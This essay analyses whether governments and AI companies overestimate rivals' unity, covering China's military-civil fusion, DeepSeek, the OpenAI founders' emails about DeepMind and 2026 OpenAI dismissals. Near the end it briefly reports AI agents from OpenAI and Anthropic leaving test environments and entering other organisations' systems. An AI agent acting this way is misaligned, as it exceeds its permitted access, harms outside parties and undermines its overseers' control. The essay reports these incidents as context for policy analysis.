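Present coordination is the hardest of these to observe. By 2023 the fusion commission had counterparts in the provinces and some cities. The industry ministry and several parts of the military had their own fusion offices, while the defence science agency issued guidance and oversaw programmes of its own. An outsider could see this as a chain of command or as many agencies competing over the same policy. Kania testified that it was hard to tell how effectively these bodies coordinated.

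An official deciding whether to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company should worry mostly about compulsion, since the army might demand the chips later. Ford's caution makes some sense here even if his description of China was wrong. But judging whether a company's behaviour reveals the government's intentions requires knowing about coordination, and evidence that the party *could* have ordered the behaviour doesn't show that it did.

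### DeepSeek

The reaction to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, shows how easily people move from one to the other. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled leading American ones. In March OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek was "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", and warned that the Communist Party could compel it to manipulate its models to cause harm.

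The warning about compulsion is hard to dispute, but the claim of existing control was much stronger, and the public record at the time pointed to a private venture. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it through High-Flyer, his hedge fund. In 2024 he told a Chinese interviewer that the company's problem was the American embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

Officials then took a closer interest. Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a meeting on the day R1 came out, and Xi received him with other entrepreneurs in February. In March the technology news site The Information reported restrictions on foreign travel by some DeepSeek employees. In August the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, but that the company ran into technical problems training its next model on them. It then used Nvidia's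 chips for training and planned to use Huawei's for inference (running the finished model). If this is right, officials could get DeepSeek to try Huawei's chips but could not make it train on them when they did not work.

Even DeepSeek's plan to use Huawei's chips for inference is hard to interpret from outside. The company might have wanted to please the government, or it might have been unable to buy enough Nvidia chips.

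DeepSeek's military role is similarly ambiguous. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence operations, and that procurement records for the military and defence industry mentioned it more than 150 times. Such support would be evidence of cooperation. The mentions alone are weaker evidence, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models, including a military supplier that has had no contact with the company.

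### Is rivalry making China more centralized?

Another reader of Sourbut's objection argued in 2023 that his distinctions would not matter for long. This reader expected that once AI became powerful enough, competition would push governments to nationalise their AI companies, and any government that held back would see that it was losing and do the same.

Some evidence suggests that China's effort is becoming more coordinated. Cheung (2025) writes in *Back to the Future* that Xi's government has spent a decade preparing for economic rupture with the United States, and expects China's militarization to accelerate. Kania testified that American technology restrictions, especially on semiconductors, were likely to make military-civil fusion more urgent for Chinese leaders. The party has also set up committees inside technology companies and made favourable financing conditional on serving its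 goals.

American policy could add to this by changing companies' incentives. Kania and Laskai thought visible military work was a liability for companies such as Alibaba and Huawei because it could cost them business abroad. If the United States treats every Chinese company as an arm of the military, a company loses much of that business whatever it does, so it has less reason to refuse military work. An exaggerated belief in Chinese unity would then become more accurate because American policy had acted on it.

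But the timing suggests American policy is at most part of the explanation. Chinese leaders were pursuing integration decades before the current rivalry, and Xi's fusion commission predates both Ford's speech and the Biden administration's broad chip controls of October 2022.

The government also says less about fusion than it used to. The outline of the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 does not mention it directly. Chinese leaders may have dropped the policy, or only a phrase that alarms foreigners. McFaul and colleagues had noticed the term becoming rarer before the plan appeared, but they thought the underlying goals had not changed.

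The government was also slow to write the policy into law. China's legislature put a law to promote military-civil fusion on its agenda in 2012, but by 2020 it was still a draft. Kania and Laskai suggested that Chinese leaders might not feel ready to set the system down in law while the organisations involved were still experimenting with it.

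## Do AI companies overestimate the unity of their rivals?

Most of the evidence on how AI companies see one another comes from emails, court records, news reports and the companies' own statements. Researchers can check whether Jervis's claim fits particular cases in these documents, much as he did with diplomatic history. But they can't tell how often companies misjudge a rival's unity, because the documents cover only a few episodes that ended up in court or in the newspapers.

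The richest collection comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he founded in 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others. Habryka's *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman* (2024) brings together the founders' emails from court filings and OpenAI's own posts. The record is partial because OpenAI published some of the emails to win an argument with Musk, and many passages are redacted. A jury and judge sided with Altman in May 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the case was about OpenAI's turn toward profit, not whether the founders had judged their rivals correctly.

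### What OpenAI's founders believed about DeepMind

They worried most about DeepMind, a London AI company that Demis Hassabis co-founded in 2010 and sold to Google in 2014. When Altman proposed the project to Musk in May 2015, he argued that if people were going to build powerful AI anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. According to Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*, Brockman later testified that the first thing he remembered Musk asking at an early dinner was whether Hassabis was evil.

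In February 2016 Musk wrote to Brockman that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they shared his concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". By December 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI had a 0% chance of mattering next to DeepMind and Google unless it changed dramatically, and that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands.

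Musk probably used the phrase "one mind" to describe DeepMind's aim as he saw it, that a single AI or a single person should end up in charge. If so, the phrase is not an example of the error Jervis described, although it sounds like one. Musk could have believed that DeepMind's researchers constantly quarrelled and still feared what Hassabis would do with their work.

One of Altman's emails is more relevant to Jervis's hypothesis. On 11 December 2015, two hours before OpenAI's public launch, he told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would try to kill OpenAI by making massive counteroffers to everyone there the next day. He said DeepMind seemed to be "planning to go to war" and had been cornering people at a research conference. He suggested raising everyone's pay at OpenAI by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

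Altman saw a set of job offers as a single campaign to destroy his organisation, and he may have been right. Musk testified in 2025 that Hassabis and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, did everything they could to keep Sutskever at Google, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. But many companies were bidding for AI researchers at the time, and DeepMind could have made generous offers simply because it wanted the people. Two months after the launch, Brockman listed some of the offers he knew about, including one from Facebook of about $1.25 million a year and several from Apple of $550,000 in cash.

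The founders also knew a good deal about divisions inside Google, which then had two main AI groups, DeepMind and Google Brain. Google did not combine them until April 2023 (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). While recruiting in 2016, Brockman described one researcher as the best person at Brain and another as a "DeepMind loyalist".

In a July 2017 email included in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), Sutskever, who had worked at Brain, estimated that Brain had around 100,000 GPUs (the chips used to train AI) and that DeepMind had rented 5,000 for its Go-playing program. He had also heard that people at Brain used up everyone's quotas at DeepMind when they ran their neural networks. He evidently did not think of Google as a single, well-run organization.

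Nine days later, Musk forwarded a newspaper article about the Chinese government's 2030 AI plan and wrote, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." Brockman agreed completely. The founders had friends and former colleagues at Google, so they could write about its chip quotas, but they referred to China simply as "they", as in the AI race narrative. This fits Jervis's view that the error comes from ignorance. However, Musk's email was one line long and sent at 3:30 a.m., so it may not reflect his considered opinion of Chinese politics.

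Musk had heard about divisions inside DeepMind too. In 2018 Shivon Zilis, his liaison with OpenAI, passed on rumours that some DeepMind staff used private Twitter messages because they didn't trust Hassabis not to read their email, and that part of Hassabis's inner group met without phones in a London coffee shop to talk away from him. These rumours circulated among Hassabis's rivals, so they may be false. If they were true, DeepMind was divided, but its staff evidently thought Hassabis had a lot of power over them.

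OpenAI's founders knew their own quarrels in far more detail than DeepMind's. In the same September 2017 email that mentions an AGI dictatorship, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his proposed terms could give him absolute control over AGI. They also told Altman that they did not understand why being chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. The founders usually wrote about DeepMind as if it were just Hassabis. Jervis would have expected this difference, but it is weak evidence for his hypothesis, since an email about who should control OpenAI will naturally focus on OpenAI's disputes.

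### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

The founders may have been more mistaken about Hassabis's power over Google than about his power within DeepMind. DeepMind tried for years to win more independence from Google and failed, according to a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* investigation by Parmy Olson, summarised in techyes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. DeepMind's founders had reportedly proposed a legal structure like a nonprofit's because they thought no single corporation should control the powerful AI they were trying to build.

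Musk often wrote "DeepMind/Google", as if the two were one competitor. If Olson's account is right, DeepMind and Google disagreed even about who should control AGI. But Musk's shorthand worked well enough for judging how hard it would be to compete with them, because DeepMind could still spend Google's money. Andrej Karpathy, then at Tesla, estimated in January 2018 that DeepMind had cost about $250 million to run in 2016, not counting computing power, while its parent company earned about $20 billion.

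The belief that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands looks weaker. He could not win independence for his own company, so he was unlikely to have the last word on what Google did with its most valuable technology. Events in 2026 also suggest that he lacked this control. According to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, Google agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for essentially anything the government wants, although Hassabis had sold DeepMind on condition that nothing like this would happen. A researcher, Alex Turner, tried to prevent the agreement, failed and resigned. In August, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive to become the unit's chairman. OpenAI's founders could not have known any of this in 2017, and Google might have chosen to let him decide how its technology was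 used.

Evidence of division can't refute the fear about Hassabis's aims, because the leader of a divided company can still do harm. The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024) reports that Nando de Freitas, who worked directly under Hassabis at DeepMind, called most of the emails' claims about the company "absolute rubbish". He said that its staff were simply scientists and had opened their labs to Musk. De Freitas knew DeepMind well, and by then he worked for Microsoft, so he had little commercial reason to defend it. But he was defending his own past work as well as his former boss. The bid for independence is also ambiguous, since Hassabis might have wanted to keep AGI away from any single company or just to free himself from supervision.

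Musk's emails are also hard to use as evidence of misperception because he thought it was prudent to overestimate rivals. In February 2016 he wrote that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", and he later scolded OpenAI's leaders for underestimating them. Someone who deliberately prepares for a stronger rival than he expects has not misperceived that rival, although after a few years he may come to believe his own exaggeration.

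### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

Outsiders could now make a similar mistake about OpenAI. On 9 October 2026 the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides. OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

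Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident involving its AI agents. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been doing what the researchers' letter called "cross-company work" on OpenAI's commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

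Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher might break a rule about information because he thinks safety requires it. On either account, people inside OpenAI disagreed about what they could share and with whom. Anyone at a rival company who discussed monitoring with Balesni in September might have taken his position for OpenAI's, as Allied governments took Motono's for Japan's. After the dismissals, the same person might have made the opposite mistake and decided that the whole company had turned against monitoring. What OpenAI's rivals concluded is not public.

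The three researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. If so, the company will look more united from outside even if its staff disagree as much as before.

### Accidents that look like policy

An AI system can also do something that nobody at the company intended. In *Beyond the AI Race*, an essay from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Xiao warns that observers could mistake a malfunctioning system for a coordinated attack. AI systems act quickly, so officials would have little time to find out what had happened, and the United States and China trust each other too little to assume it was an accident. This is a prediction, and Xiao gives no example of it happening.

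An observer who mistook a company's accident for a government attack would have to believe both that it was deliberate and that the government ordered it, as in the example of the coastguard ship. Accidents that might be misread this way have already happened. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their AI agents left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission could open formal investigations as early as December 2026.

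The public reaction so far gives little support to Xiao's warning. Chan's report, for example, describes "rogue AI agents", not an attack by OpenAI. But these cases were easy to interpret, because the companies explained what had happened and observers had little reason to suspect a government plot.

A harder case would be a Chinese company's agent that entered the network of an American electricity supplier. If the company called this an accident, American officials who thought Chinese companies acted for the state would find the explanation hard to believe, like the observer in the earlier calculation who thinks the centre controls 90% of what happens. But assuming it was an accident would also be unsafe, because a government might disguise a real attack as a malfunction.

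Xiao suggests that the two countries hold exercises on system failures and explore ways to communicate about incidents whose source is uncertain. These measures would help most if each government could quickly find out what its own companies' systems had done, since otherwise it would have little to tell the other side.

### How companies differ from states

Jervis's main examples were states. One reason to expect the error to be less common between companies is that companies may really be more united. A chief executive can give binding orders and dismiss people who ignore them, as OpenAI's leaders did in October 2026. Bismarck's instructions to his consul in Samoa had to cross half the world, while an AI company's leaders can often speak to employees in person. An observer who assumes that a rival company is following its leader's plan will therefore be right more often than one who assumes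 the same about a state.

A chief executive's control has limits, since he may answer to an owner, as Hassabis did, or to a board that turns against him. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within a week. In the days between, a rival trying to work out OpenAI's plans would have had trouble telling who was in charge.

The second reason is that rivals know more about each other. AI companies regularly recruit from their competitors, whereas foreign ministries rarely hire each other's diplomats. Sutskever brought what he knew about Google to OpenAI, and de Freitas went from DeepMind to Microsoft. Axios reported that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving with several colleagues to start a company. But people who change jobs are not a fair sample, since some leave because of a dispute, and what they know about their old employer soon goes out of date.

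Companies also used to learn about each other from published research. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that around 2015 Google had DeepMind, Google Brain and "many, many different efforts they were publishing". An outsider could see from the papers alone that Google had more than one AI programme.

That source of information has shrunk. In January 2016, after Hassabis wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI was dangerous, Sutskever told his co-founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup". The leading companies now publish much less about how they build their models, and the October dismissals give employees another reason to be careful about what they tell outsiders, so rivals have to rely more on official spokespeople, whose job is to present a single position. DeepMind in 2016, which published much of its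 research and showed Musk around its labs, was probably easier for a rival to understand than any leading AI company is today.
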